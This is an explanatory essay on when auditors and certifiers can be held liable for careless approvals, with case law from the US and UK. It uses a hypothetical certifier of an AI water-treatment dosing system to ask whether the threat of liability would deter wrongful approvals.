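# Legal Liability of Auditors and Certifiers, and Whether It Could Deter Wrongful Approvals of AI Systems

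## How is liability supposed to keep auditors and certifiers honest?

Auditors, credit rating agencies and product certifiers are private firms that examine things for people who cannot do so themselves. An auditor is an outside examiner who gives a reasoned opinion on a client's accounts, records or practices. A certifier declares that a product, system or organisation meets a stated standard. Investors, shoppers and regulators act on these verdicts, and some of them lose money or get hurt when a verdict is wrong. Courts sometimes make the examiner compensate the victims, and the prospect of having to pay should give examiners a reason to be careful. Firms have now begun to sell audits and certificates of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which raises the question of whether the threat of liability would have the same effect on them.

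In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI system that controls chemical dosing at water treatment works, where a human operator approves each change the system proposes. The developer wants its customers to drop the approval step, but they will do so only if an outside certifier confirms that the system can run safely with less human oversight. The developer pays a certifier $4 million to assess this. The certifier tests the system under ordinary conditions and issues the certificate. It skips a further round of tests with faulty sensors, which would have cost it $2 million and cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. Some months later a sensor fails, the system overdoses the supply, and a town drinks the water before anyone notices. Most of the $500 million in harm falls on residents who become ill, and some falls on businesses that close for weeks although nobody in them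 was hurt and none of their property was damaged. None of these people had a contract with the certifier, and few had heard of it.

This was a wrongful approval, meaning a favourable verdict that careful work would not have supported, because the sensor tests would have exposed the fault. A certifier that tests carefully and still misses something has made a mistake, but has not given a wrongful approval. The law determines whether the townspeople can make the certifier pay, but whether the prospect of paying would have led it to run the tests depends on its incentives, starting with who hires it.

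### What gatekeepers vouch for, and who pays them

A company's auditor vouches for its financial statements, and a rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Product certifiers vouch for physical goods. American insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test appliances, and a century later its mark appeared on more than sixteen billion new products a year, according to Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* Other firms inspect farms and factories for food safety or working conditions. Legal scholars call all of them gatekeepers, meaning private parties whose approval a client needs or wants, and who can stop misconduct by withholding it.

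The people who rely on an auditor's or certifier's verdict rarely pay for it. Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, observes that auditors ought to answer to investors, but investors are too scattered to choose or supervise one, so the company's managers hire and fire the auditor. Verbruggen (2022), in *Tort Liability of Private Safety Auditors in Global Value Chains*, describes a similar arrangement in supply chains, where supermarkets and clothing brands require their suppliers to pass inspections, but the supplier hires and pays the inspecting firm. Research he summarises found that inspectors were more lenient with clients who paid them, and more lenient still when they could sell those clients consulting or training or when rivals undercut them on price. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed 260 workers, many of them reportedly trapped behind locked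 emergency exits. Auditors had certified only weeks earlier that the factory met a private standard for safe working conditions.

A gatekeeper that refuses approval can lose the client to a competitor, and it usually loses nothing by approving. It is hard to measure how much this incentive biases verdicts, because outsiders seldom know what the right verdict was. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) partly avoids this problem by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after one of them changed who paid. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until July 1974. Before Standard & Poor's switched, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. After the switch, Standard & Poor's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which closed the gap. They rose only for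 bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

The switch to issuer payment may have made ratings more informative as well as higher, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies made the switch, their ratings predicted default more accurately and in a more timely way, relative to those of agencies paid by investors.

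Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat give clearer evidence of false reporting, because independent technicians repeated the auditors' readings. Industrial plants there hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of them. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, rechecked a fifth of their readings and, in the second year, tied their pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and these plants began to pollute less.

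Some auditors worked under the old and new terms at the same time, for different plants, and they reported more truthfully under the new terms. This suggests that the old arrangement, rather than unusually dishonest auditors, explains the false reports. But the four changes were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from taking payment out of the client's hands and how much from the rechecks.

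### What a victim has to prove

Most claims against a careless auditor or certifier are for negligence, which means failing to take the care the law requires and so causing loss to someone who was owed that care. A claimant has to prove four things.

A negligence claim first requires a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take care towards a particular person or class of people. Verbruggen explains that English courts decide whether a safety auditor owes this duty to outsiders largely by looking at what it contracted to examine, for whom and why. If they find no duty, the auditor is not liable in negligence, however bad its work was. The residents of the town are third parties, meaning people outside the contract between certifier and client, so they would have to persuade a court that the certifier owed them a duty. This would be harder for the closed businesses because they suffered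 pure economic loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property, and courts are much slower to recognise a duty to prevent it.

The claimants must then show breach, meaning that the certifier fell below the standard of a reasonably careful one. That may depend on whether competent certifiers of such systems tested them with faulty sensors, but a young trade may have no settled practice to compare against.

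Causation in a case like this requires that proper tests would have revealed the fault and that the certificate affected what the waterworks did. If the waterworks would have dropped human approval anyway, the certifier's carelessness made no difference. Auditors have won on this ground. In *Maxwell, Andrew J. v. KPMG LLP*, a federal appeals court in Chicago held that an auditor's approval of a company's accounts had neither influenced the company's ruinous purchase of another firm shortly before the dot-com bust nor caused the market's collapse. Finally, the claimants must prove their loss and put a figure on it, which is simple enough for hospital bills.

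Other kinds of liability change what the claimant has to show about the certifier's conduct or state of mind. Under strict liability, the certifier pays for the harm whether or not it took care, so an argument about sensor tests would be irrelevant. Scholars disagree about whether gatekeepers should ever face strict liability. Fraud requires much more than carelessness. US securities fraud claims require scienter, a knowing or reckless state of mind, which a certifier that honestly believed in its certificate would ordinarily lack. In criminal cases, a prosecutor brings the charge and has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to a fine, a ban from the profession or, for individuals, prison.

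### Reputation as the everyday discipline

Making a certifier pay for a disaster caused by an AI system needs some justification, since the developer built the system and profited from it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the standard account. He used the term gatekeeper liability for liability on private parties who did not commit the misconduct and are not its main beneficiaries, but "who are able to disrupt misconduct" by refusing to cooperate. The reason for holding them liable is that threatening the wrongdoer directly may not be enough. Misconduct can be hard to detect, and as Partnoy points out, a penalty cannot take more from a company than the company owns. A developer worth $50 million has little more to fear from a $500 million accident than from a $50 million one.

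Gatekeepers also face different gains and risks than their clients do. The developer stands to earn a great deal by removing the human operators, while the certifier earns only its fee. For that fee, a certifier that bends the rules risks a reputation that it built over many engagements and that all its other clients pay for. If it has a hundred clients of equal size, it is risking ninety-nine fees to keep one. If reputation were a sufficient deterrent, there would be little need for courts, because certifiers would refuse bad clients out of self-interest and the market would drop any that did not.

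Partnoy objects that a firm will sacrifice its reputation when doing so is profitable. He imagines a gatekeeper that accepts a $5 fee to vouch that securities worth $25 are worth $50. Buyers will trust the gatekeeper less once they find out, but it still profits from lying if the future fees it expects to lose are worth less than $5 today. Several common circumstances can make lying profitable.

Errors by auditors and certifiers may never come to light. Buyers of shares see only the price, which moves for many reasons besides the quality of the audit, so it is hard for them to tell afterwards that the auditor was wrong. Safety certificates pose a similar problem. In the water case, a careless certifier has no accident 98% of the time, compared with 99% for a careful one. A customer who judged certifiers by their accident records would need to see several hundred certificates from each to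 tell that difference from luck.

One client may come to matter too much to an auditor. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia and a leading writer on gatekeepers, told Multinational Monitor (2002) that an auditor once had to be irrational to risk its reputation for a client that brought in less than 1% of its revenue. That changed with consulting, as auditors came to treat the audit as a way to reach senior managers and sell them software and management advice worth far more than the audit itself.

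Not all the evidence on this point supports Coffee. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* describes research by the accounting scholar David Larcker, who compared clients' accruals (the gap between reported earnings and cash flow) with the share of the audit firm's revenue that each client provided. Audit firms that depended heavily on a client were more careful with its accounts, which Larcker attributed to fear for their reputation. Large accruals are only a rough sign of doctored earnings, so the finding does not settle the worry about dominant clients. It does suggest that a big client's collapse would be widely noticed.

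A firm's interests can also differ from those of the people in it. The partner who signs off an audit earns more by keeping the client happy, while the damage from a bad verdict falls on the whole firm. Fox notes that the partner bears at most a fraction of the loss, and that this fraction shrinks as the firm grows. Someone close to retirement, or focused on this year's bonus, has even less reason to protect the firm's reputation ten years from now.

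When the law requires a firm's approval, the firm can sell it even to clients who doubt its worth. Partnoy calls this privilege a regulatory licence. He counted more than a hundred provisions of US federal regulations that referred to Underwriters Laboratories, and hundreds of legal rules that depended on credit ratings. A shortage of alternatives has a similar effect. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* notes that KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, kept the US Treasury and Citigroup as clients after a record fine over tax-shelter crimes in 2005.

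Finally, a new firm has no reputation to lose. In McLennan and Park's model in *The Market for Liars*, equally skilled auditors behave differently because those with a good reputation fear losing it more than those without one. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, sorts the firms now checking AI systems into established auditors and law firms, publicly accredited bodies, and specialist newcomers, and notes that the newcomers so far lack the incumbents' reputational capital. Even an old firm may have earned its reputation for different work. If it has audited balance sheets for a century, that gives a waterworks little evidence of how well it can test a dosing system.

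### When the threat of liability is enough

Liability can make up the shortfall by attaching a price to errors that the market overlooks or forgives. How high must the price be? A gatekeeper that wants to minimise its costs will, as Partnoy puts the standard theory, spend money on monitoring only while each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar of expected liability. For a single precaution, such as the sensor tests, this gives a simple condition. The certifier takes the precaution only if

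**c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × D**

where c is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of harm without it and with it, q is the chance that a court makes the certifier pay if harm occurs, and D is the damages.

In the water case, the tests cost $2 million and cut the probability of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. This reduces expected harm by 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, so the tests are well worth their cost to the town. If the certifier always had to pay for the harm in full, testing would save it the same $5 million, and it would run the tests. If it had to pay in only one case in ten, the tests would still cost it $2 million but save it only 0.01 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $0.5 million, so it would not run them.

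The tests would be worthwhile for the certifier only if its chance of having to pay damages were above 40%, and the chance can easily be lower when victims have to prove several things. If they have a 50% chance of establishing a duty, a 50% chance of proving breach and a 40% chance of proving causation, their overall chance is 10%. Larger damages could also make the tests worthwhile. With the chance of paying still at 10%, the award would have to exceed $2 billion, and the certifier would need to have that much to lose.

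The condition assumes that q is the same whether or not the certifier tests. That fairly describes strict liability but understates the incentive to test under negligence. If courts applied a negligence rule without error, a certifier that ran the tests would owe nothing even if an accident followed. Testing would then remove its whole exposure of 0.02 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $1 million. That is twice the earlier figure but half the cost of the tests. The chance of paying would have to exceed 20% for testing to save the certifier money.

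The same calculation can include damage to the certifier's reputation. Under the original condition, the tests pay for themselves only if an accident costs the certifier more than $200 million on average. Liability at one in ten accounts for $50 million of that. Lost business would have to account for the other $150 million, which equals the fees from nearly forty clients like this one.

A certifier that already knows about a fault has more reason to refuse approval. Laby's *Differentiating Gatekeepers* gives the traditional view that a gatekeeper will stop misconduct if the liability or reputational harm it expects from letting it pass exceeds its fees. Suppose the certifier had run the sensor tests, found the fault, and put the chance of an accident at one in two. Approving the system would earn it a $4 million fee but expose it to an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $25 million,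 so it would refuse. The same weak threat would not persuade it to spend $2 million finding out whether a fault exists. Remaining ignorant costs it less, and a rule confined to fraud would do little to change that.

A severe penalty achieves little when q is close to zero, as it was in Gujarat. Auditors there could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and the regulator could also void their reports for other plants. But Duflo and colleagues write that the regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Some auditors charged less than it cost to take the readings.

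Real firms will depart from the formula. A certifier may test more than the formula requires if it fears ruin, or less if it can pass its legal costs on to clients or insurers, since, as Partnoy notes, a cost that someone else bears does little to change behaviour. The threat of liability can also be too strong. Langenbucher reports the objection that open-ended claims push auditors to recommend compliance work that isn't worth its cost, and that auditors who cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones will charge them all for the average risk. If courts reliably awarded $1 billion for the $500 million accident, the certifier would be willing to spend up to $10 million on tests that save the town $5 million, and it would pass as much of that bill as it could on to developers whose systems had nothing wrong with them.

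## When is an audit negligent, and when can the client recover?

The client has a simpler claim against a careless auditor than anyone else does. It hired the auditor, so the auditor's duty of care to it is rarely in doubt. The client still has to prove breach, causation and loss, and it may lose even after proving all three if its own managers were dishonest.

### What a competent audit includes

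Auditors cannot check every transaction, and dishonest managers may deceive them, so even a careful auditor can approve false accounts. Courts therefore ask whether the auditor did the work a reasonably competent auditor would have done, rather than whether its opinion was right.

Professional standards specify what competence requires. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes them for audits of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), an auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who use the accounts. This is a high level of assurance, but not certainty. To reach it, the auditor must gather enough evidence to support its opinion, weigh evidence both for and against what managers say, and assume neither that the managers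 are honest nor that they are dishonest. It must also document its evidence, which lets a court later compare its work with the standards.

That comparison can be simple. Solicitors Journal's *Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme v Crowe UK* describes a company that raised about £4.2 million from investors to buy fine wine, but that its two directors ran as a Ponzi scheme. The directors claimed that the company had cash on deposit with a firm in Bermuda, but that firm had no bank account. The audit firm Crowe approved the accounts for seven years without ever obtaining sufficient evidence that the money existed or that the company could get it back. In March 2026 the High Court in London found that Crowe had breached its duty in each of those years.

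Many people expect more from an audit than the reasonable assurance it provides. This difference is called the expectation gap, and it matters most when there has been a fraud. Someone who lost money may assume that the auditor promised there was none. The PCAOB's *AS 1015* said that the auditor "is not an insurer" and that the later discovery of a misstatement does not by itself prove that the audit was careless. AS 1000, which replaced it, has no such remark about insurers and opens with the auditor's obligation to protect investors. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which speaks for US audit firms, had objected to the draft of AS 1000, arguing that people might misunderstand the auditor's role and confuse it with a legal duty owed to investors.

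### What a better audit would have changed

A client can prove that its auditor was careless and still recover nothing. Orrick's *English High Court Sheds Light on the Scope of an Auditor’s Duty* (2024) covers a claim by Ickenham Travel Group, which said its auditor's failure to notice accounting irregularities had forced it to sell a business too cheaply, at a loss of £6 million. The judge agreed that the auditor had fallen short of the standard of a reasonably competent auditor. But Ickenham did not prove that it had lost money on the sale, so the auditor won.

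Both directors of the wine company were behind the fraud, so an auditor who reported its suspicions to them would have achieved nothing. The company's liquidators therefore argued that a competent auditor would have resigned and explained why, and that the shareholders would then have stepped in to save the wine. They also argued that Crowe should have warned the shareholders directly. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Causation, statutory architecture, and the limits of auditor liability* (2026), auditing standards mention taking concerns to shareholders, but the judge read this as permission and held that auditors have no legal duty to do so.

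He then estimated what a proper audit would have been worth to the company. At the end of 2016 the company held about £4.4 million of wine, but the directors could have sold much of it before anyone stopped them, which left £2.85 million to save. He put the chance that shareholders would have acted effectively at 10%, which made the lost chance worth £285,000. He subtracted selling costs and money the company had already received, then halved the remainder because of the directors' fraud, which left Crowe to pay £101,966 plus interest. In July 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme v Crowe*, the judge ordered the company to pay most of Crowe's legal costs because it had recovered only about 1.6% of its claim.

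### Which losses count

Under English law, a client cannot recover every loss that it would have avoided but for the auditor's mistake. Suppose that the developer in the water case expands because it has obtained its safety certificate, and then loses money when a rival undercuts its prices. The developer would not have expanded without the certificate, but it cannot recover this loss because the purpose of a safety certificate is not to protect against competition. The leading case on this limit is the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society (Appellant) v Grant Thornton UK LLP (Respondent)* (2021).

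The society, a small mutual lender, borrowed money to fund mortgages. It entered into interest rate swaps, contracts whose value moves with interest rates, to protect itself against rising borrowing costs. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, advised it every year from 2006 that it could use hedge accounting, a method that kept swings in the value of the swaps from showing up in its capital. In 2013 Grant Thornton realised that this advice was wrong. The society had to restate its accounts, which then showed less capital than its regulator required. The society paid more than £32 million to end the swaps early.

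Two lower courts held that the society could not recover this cost, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It looked at why the society had wanted the advice, what risk the advice was supposed to guard against, and whether the loss came from that risk. The society had asked whether it could use hedge accounting to run its mortgage business within the capital rules. If the answer was wrong, the society risked building up swaps and then running short of capital, which is what happened. One of the judges, Lord Leggatt, reached the same result by asking whether the society would still have suffered the loss if the advice had been correct. It would not have, because the swaps would then have been an effective hedge.

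The court nevertheless halved the damages because the society had bought swaps that were badly matched to its mortgages. Under the rule of contributory negligence, a client that is partly to blame for its loss bears part of it. Grant Thornton owed £13.4 million in the end, according to City AM's *Supreme Court rules Grant Thornton owes Manchester Building Society £13.4m*.

The purpose of an ordinary audit can cover a much wider range of losses than the purpose of this accounting advice did. Grant Thornton had also audited AssetCo, whose managers were trading dishonestly. According to the law reporter ICLR, the High Court ruled that an auditor can be liable for a client's general trading losses if the client relied on a negligent audit to keep trading and a competent audit would have uncovered most of the dishonesty. Mondaq's *Auditors negligence giving information only advice as a professional*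 reports that the court awarded about £22 million, with a 25% reduction for AssetCo's own fault. An appeal later cut the award by almost £7 million.

### When the client's managers committed the fraud

A company can act only through people, so the law generally treats what managers do and know while running it as the company's own conduct and knowledge. Under this rule, called imputation, a company can be blamed for a fraud that its managers concealed from its shareholders. Imputation halved the company's damages in the wine case, and in New York it can defeat a company's whole claim.

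The New York Court of Appeals' *Kirschner v KPMG LLP* (2010) arose from the collapse of Refco, a large US derivatives broker. In October 2005, two months after selling shares to the public, Refco disclosed that its chief executive had used loans to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in bad debt, and it soon filed for bankruptcy. A trustee acting for unpaid creditors sued KPMG and other advisers, accusing them of helping with the fraud or carelessly failing to notice it. His claims had belonged to Refco, so any defence that worked against Refco would also work against him.

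The court sided with the advisers, four votes to three. Imputation made Refco a party to the fraud, and under the doctrine of in pari delicto ("in equal fault"), a court will not help one wrongdoer recover from another. The majority applied the doctrine even to claims against auditors who had only been careless, and compared a company in Refco's position to an arsonist who gets burned and sues the fire department.

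New York makes an exception for managers who have totally abandoned the company's interests, for example by looting it. Refco's managers did not qualify, because their fraud had kept the company in business and helped it attract investors. The trustee argued that a fraud that ends in bankruptcy must have been against the company's interests. The majority refused to count harm from the fraud's discovery, because almost every fraud hurts the company once discovered, and the exception would then cover nearly all of them.

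The majority also defended the rule as good policy, arguing that it gives companies a reason to choose honest managers and that KPMG's owners were no less innocent than Refco's creditors. It said auditors already paid heavily after frauds, citing a $97.5 million settlement between PwC and shareholders of the insurer AIG. The dissenting judges replied that the ruling would in effect immunise auditors whenever a manager committed fraud, and would give auditors less reason to look for it. They also denied that a fraud helps an insolvent company by keeping it in business, since the company may only sink deeper into debt.

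The dissent is more convincing than the majority about incentives. Small shareholders in a listed company can do little to supervise its chief executive, whereas checking the accounts is the auditor's job. The AIG settlement shows that auditors have reason to fear a lawsuit only where people other than the client can sue, and often those people cannot.

Courts elsewhere have been less protective of auditors. New Jersey's highest court ruled in 2006 that a negligent auditor cannot use managers' fraud to defeat a claim brought for innocent shareholders, but can still use that defence against large shareholders who could have supervised the company. Pennsylvania allows the defence to auditors who were careless but not to those who colluded with the managers. New York's position may have softened a little. The New York Law Journal's *The Adverse Interest Exception to the In Pari Delicto Defense*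 (2019) describes an appeal ruling that revived a claim by the liquidators of several hedge funds against the funds' auditors, on the ground that a company's continued existence does not automatically benefit it.

### Colonial Bank

Imputation was also central to the case of Colonial Bank, an Alabama bank that failed in August 2009 with about $24 billion in assets. Its largest mortgage customer, Taylor Bean & Whitaker, ran up overdrafts, which Colonial employees helped to hide. Taylor Bean later gave Colonial mortgages that did not exist, were worthless or had already been sold to others. PwC audited Colonial throughout and noticed none of this. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and takes over failed banks, estimated that the failure cost its insurance fund almost $3 billion. It sued PwC in 2012.

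After a four-week trial, Judge Barbara Rothstein ruled in December 2017 that PwC had been negligent. She found that auditing standards required PwC to design its audits to detect fraud, and that it had not done so. PwC had argued that it should not have to act as an insurer against a fraud that bank regulators had also missed. According to Legal Newsline's *Judge finds PwC liable to FDIC*, she concluded that PwC would have uncovered the scheme early if it had pulled individual mortgage documents to check that the collateral was there. PwC had assigned a college intern to evaluate a $589 million account.

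Colonial's parent company also sued PwC. The judge found that PwC had breached its duties to the parent too, but she rejected the parent's claim, partly because of in pari delicto and partly because Colonial's employees had obstructed the audit. The FDIC avoided this outcome only because she had ruled earlier that defences based on imputation did not apply to it. PwC called that ruling novel and said it would appeal.

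In July 2018 the judge awarded the FDIC $625 million, which The D&O Diary's *FDIC Settles PwC Colonial Bank Negligence Action for $335 Million* (2019) describes as reportedly the largest judgment ever against a US audit firm. Eight months later the FDIC settled for $335 million, just over half of that sum. It gave no reason, but The D&O Diary suggests that it may have feared losing on appeal and setting a bad precedent for other cases. Martin Gruenberg, a board member and former chair of the FDIC, voted against the settlement because PwC did not admit liability in writing, as he explained in his *Dissent from Settlement with PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP for Accounting Malpractice at Colonial Bank* (2019).

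### NMC Health

NMC Health, a hospital group based in Abu Dhabi, was once worth £8.6 billion on the London stock market. In December 2019 an investment firm that was betting against its shares accused it of hiding debts. Four months later NMC went into administration, a British insolvency procedure in which outside managers take over a failing company. The UK's financial regulator later found that NMC had kept two sets of accounts and understated its debt by $4 billion.

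EY audited NMC Health from 2012 to 2018. The group's administrators sued EY for more than £2 billion. When the trial began in May 2025, their lawyers argued that EY had carried on auditing even though it suspected managers of withholding documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Accused of Negligence at £2 Billion Trial Over NMC Health* (2025). EY denied the whole claim. After a fifteen-week trial, the two sides settled in February 2026, before the judge ruled, without any admission of liability. City AM's *EY coughs up over £100m to settle NMC Health court conflict* puts the settlement at £105.5 million, about 5% of the claim.

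In *NMC Health v EY*, Bubb Humfryes (2026) lists several questions about auditors' liability that the settlement left unanswered. They include how sophisticated a fraud must be before an auditor can be excused for missing it, and how much a court should deduct from damages when managers were fraudulent rather than careless. He also asks what losses NMC could have avoided if the people who would have received EY's warning were involved in the fraud. The same difficulty nearly eliminated the wine company's damages. He takes the low settlement as a sign that EY's arguments had serious merit, though nobody can know how the judge would have ruled.

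In November 2026 a court in Abu Dhabi found that NMC's founder, BR Shetty, had knowingly taken part in an eight-year fraud, as Paul (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi court finds NMC Health founder Dr BR Shetty liable*. The court held him and another former leader of the group liable, and took $5.4 billion as the starting point for what they must contribute. It has not yet decided how much each owes, according to EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi Court Finds NMC Leaders Liable for Fraudulent and Wrongful Trading* (2026).

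### Who holds the claim

Refco, Colonial, NMC and the wine company had all collapsed before anyone sued their auditors on their behalf. While a company is trading, its managers decide whether to sue, and they are often the people who wanted the favourable audit opinion. If they are committing fraud, a careless audit helps them hide it. Even honest managers may benefit from an overly generous opinion, since it can make borrowing cheaper or bring in customers. They have a reason to sue only when the mistake costs the company money, as it did at Manchester Building Society.

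Once a company fails, a liquidator or administrator can sue the auditor for the benefit of the company's creditors. But the managers' fraud may give the auditor a defence, and by then the company may have no money for a long trial. NMC's administrators relied on outside funders, who took back the roughly £48 million they had put in, plus a return of about £22 million. Those two sums used up two-thirds of the settlement before other costs.

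In the water case, the developer wanted the certificate, so it would have no complaint until the town was poisoned and the victims sued it. It might then try to recover the damages from the certifier, subject to any limit on liability in their contract. But the victims' claims would probably bankrupt the developer, and its liquidator would then decide whether to sue the certifier. If the developer's managers had known about the sensor fault and kept quiet, the certifier could argue that the company was a party to the deception. The residents would have no say, and unless they could sue the certifier themselves, they could only wait with the developer's other creditors for a share of whatever the liquidator recovered.

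## When can people who relied on an audit without paying for it sue?

A bank that lends to a company after reading its audited accounts has no contract with the auditor, and neither does an investor who buys shares for the same reason. If the accounts were false, both suffer pure economic loss, so they cannot sue for negligence unless a court decides that the auditor owed them a duty of care. American courts still start from two New York rulings by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, one about a sale of beans and the other about loans to a rubber importer.

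### The weighers and the auditors

In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (Cardozo, 1922), a seller of 905 bags of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight, told them who the buyer was, and asked them to send the buyer a copy of the certificate. The buyer paid by the certified weight, then found that the beans weighed 11,854 pounds less and that it had overpaid by $1,261.26. The weighers had no contract with the buyer, but Cardozo held that they owed it a duty of care because they knew that its reliance on their figure was "the end and aim of the transaction".

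Nine years later, Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, refused to give a lender the same protection against an auditor. Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber with borrowed money. In February 1924 the audit firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified its balance sheet, which showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, although Stern was insolvent. Touche supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors but not which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, insisted on audited accounts before it would lend, received one of the copies, and made a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for Touche's negligence.

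There was strong evidence that Touche had been careless. One of its junior accountants had added up what Stern's customers owed for December and reached about $645,000. A Stern employee then wrote in another $707,000 of fictitious sales. The accountant included the new figure, assuming someone would verify it later, but apparently nobody did. Seventeen invoices supposedly supported the entry, but they had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers. Cardozo accepted that a jury could call this negligent.

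He nevertheless held that Touche had owed Ultramares no duty to be careful, because otherwise a "thoughtless slip or blunder" could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The weighers in *Glanzer* could work out roughly what a mistake might cost because they knew the buyer and the size of the shipment, but Touche could not. If each of the 32 copies had led to a loss as large as Ultramares's, the total would have been $6 million, more than five times what Stern claimed to be worth.

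Cardozo also objected that lawyers who vouch for the validity of bonds would owe the same duty to everyone who bought them. He doubted that a business receiving a free certificate, as one of many possible readers, would expect more than honesty. Negligence law would also protect nearly everyone whom fraud law protected, and he thought only a legislature should make so large a change.

Ultramares could still sue for fraud, because an auditor owes honesty to everyone it expects its client to show the report to. Touche had certified its opinion that the balance sheet gave a true view of Stern's finances, but it had also certified as fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books. Cardozo held that anyone who claims to know something without knowing it commits fraud, even if they believe it. Touche's staff could not recall whether they had looked at the seventeen invoices, and admitted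 that they would have found irregularities if they had. Touche replied that it had checked a sample of about 200 invoices, but did not claim that the sample included any of the seventeen. Cardozo ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Touche had vouched for something it had never checked.

In the 1930s American auditors dropped the word "certify" from their standard report and presented their conclusion as an opinion. Product certifiers cannot do this as easily, because customers pay them to declare that a product meets a standard. *Ultramares* would support a fraud claim by the waterworks if the certifier in the water case had falsely stated that it had tested the system with faulty sensors, but not if the certificate had honestly described the narrower tests.

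### Three tests for the same careless audit

New York kept Cardozo's rule and later made it more precise. *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co* (Jasen, 1985) set three conditions, which New York courts continued to apply in cases such as *Chaikovska v Ernst & Young, LLP*. The auditor must have known that the client wanted the report for a particular purpose. The auditor must also have known which party would rely on the report for that purpose, and must have done something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party's reliance. Lawyers call this test near-privity, because privity is the relationship between parties to a contract.

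Many lenders fail to meet the third condition. The lenders in *Credit Alliance* alleged no dealings with the auditor and lost. *Empire of America Federal Savings Bank v Arthur Andersen and Co* recounts a companion case in which accountants had repeatedly vouched to a bank, in person, for their client's assets, and the bank's claim survived. In the New York case *Carter v Carlis*, the claimants had paid some of the auditor's fees, but this was not enough because they had never communicated with it.

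Brief contact with the auditor may not be enough either. In *Security Pacific Business Credit Inc v Peat Marwick Main and Co* (1992), a lender had telephoned the audit partner about the accounts before lending. A majority of the New York Court of Appeals held that a lender could not create a duty simply by making such a call. Judge Hancock, dissenting, called the result "one of the most forbidding legal barriers in the country".

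Near-privity gives an auditor a reason to avoid dealing with the people who will rely on its work. Combined with the Refco ruling, it also means that after a fraud by managers, neither the company nor the lenders the managers deceived can usually recover damages from a careless auditor.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises US case law, proposed a wider test in section 552 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977). Under section 552, an auditor owes a duty of care to a limited group of people if it intends its report to guide them, or knows that the client will pass the report on to them for that purpose. The auditor is liable only for money they lose in the transaction it had in mind, or in one much like it. It need not know their names or have any contact with them.

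Many states have adopted some version of this test. In a Massachusetts ruling included in Harvard's *Economic Harm*, a chapter of a legal casebook, the judges declined to extend liability further because the client supplies much of the information that goes into an audit and then controls who sees the report, so the auditor cannot limit its own exposure.

New Jersey's highest court went further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), holding that an auditor owes a duty of care to anyone it could reasonably foresee receiving the accounts from the audited company for a proper business purpose and relying on them. The plaintiffs had sold their business to a retail chain, Giant Stores, in return for Giant's shares, relying on accounts audited by Touche Ross. Giant had recorded assets it did not own and left out debts, and the shares became worthless. The court expected the rule to make audits more thorough,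 and thought that the audited companies, their shareholders and their customers would bear most of the added cost.

Courts in Wisconsin and Mississippi adopted similar rules, but New Jersey's legislature overrode *Rosenblum* in 1995, replacing one of the widest rules in the country with one of the narrowest. The statute requires the auditor to have known who the claimant was and which transaction the claimant had in mind, and to have told or shown the claimant that it understood this.

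Suppose a manufacturer tells its auditor that it needs audited accounts to borrow $10 million and will approach two local banks. The auditor meets Bank A, discusses the loan and confirms that the bank can rely on its report. It has no contact with Bank B. The auditor does the audit carelessly, and both banks lend. The manufacturer later sends the accounts to a supplier, which lets the manufacturer buy on credit. An investor finds the accounts in a public database and buys shares from an existing shareholder. The manufacturer fails, and both banks, the supplier and the investor lose money.

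| Who wants to sue for negligence | Near-privity (*Credit Alliance*) | Known limited group (section 552) | Reasonable foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A, which met the auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank B, which the auditor knew about but never dealt with | No, because nothing the auditor did linked it to the bank | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier | No | No, because the auditor did not know that suppliers would receive the report | Yes |
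| The investor who used the database | No | No | No, because the accounts did not come from the company |

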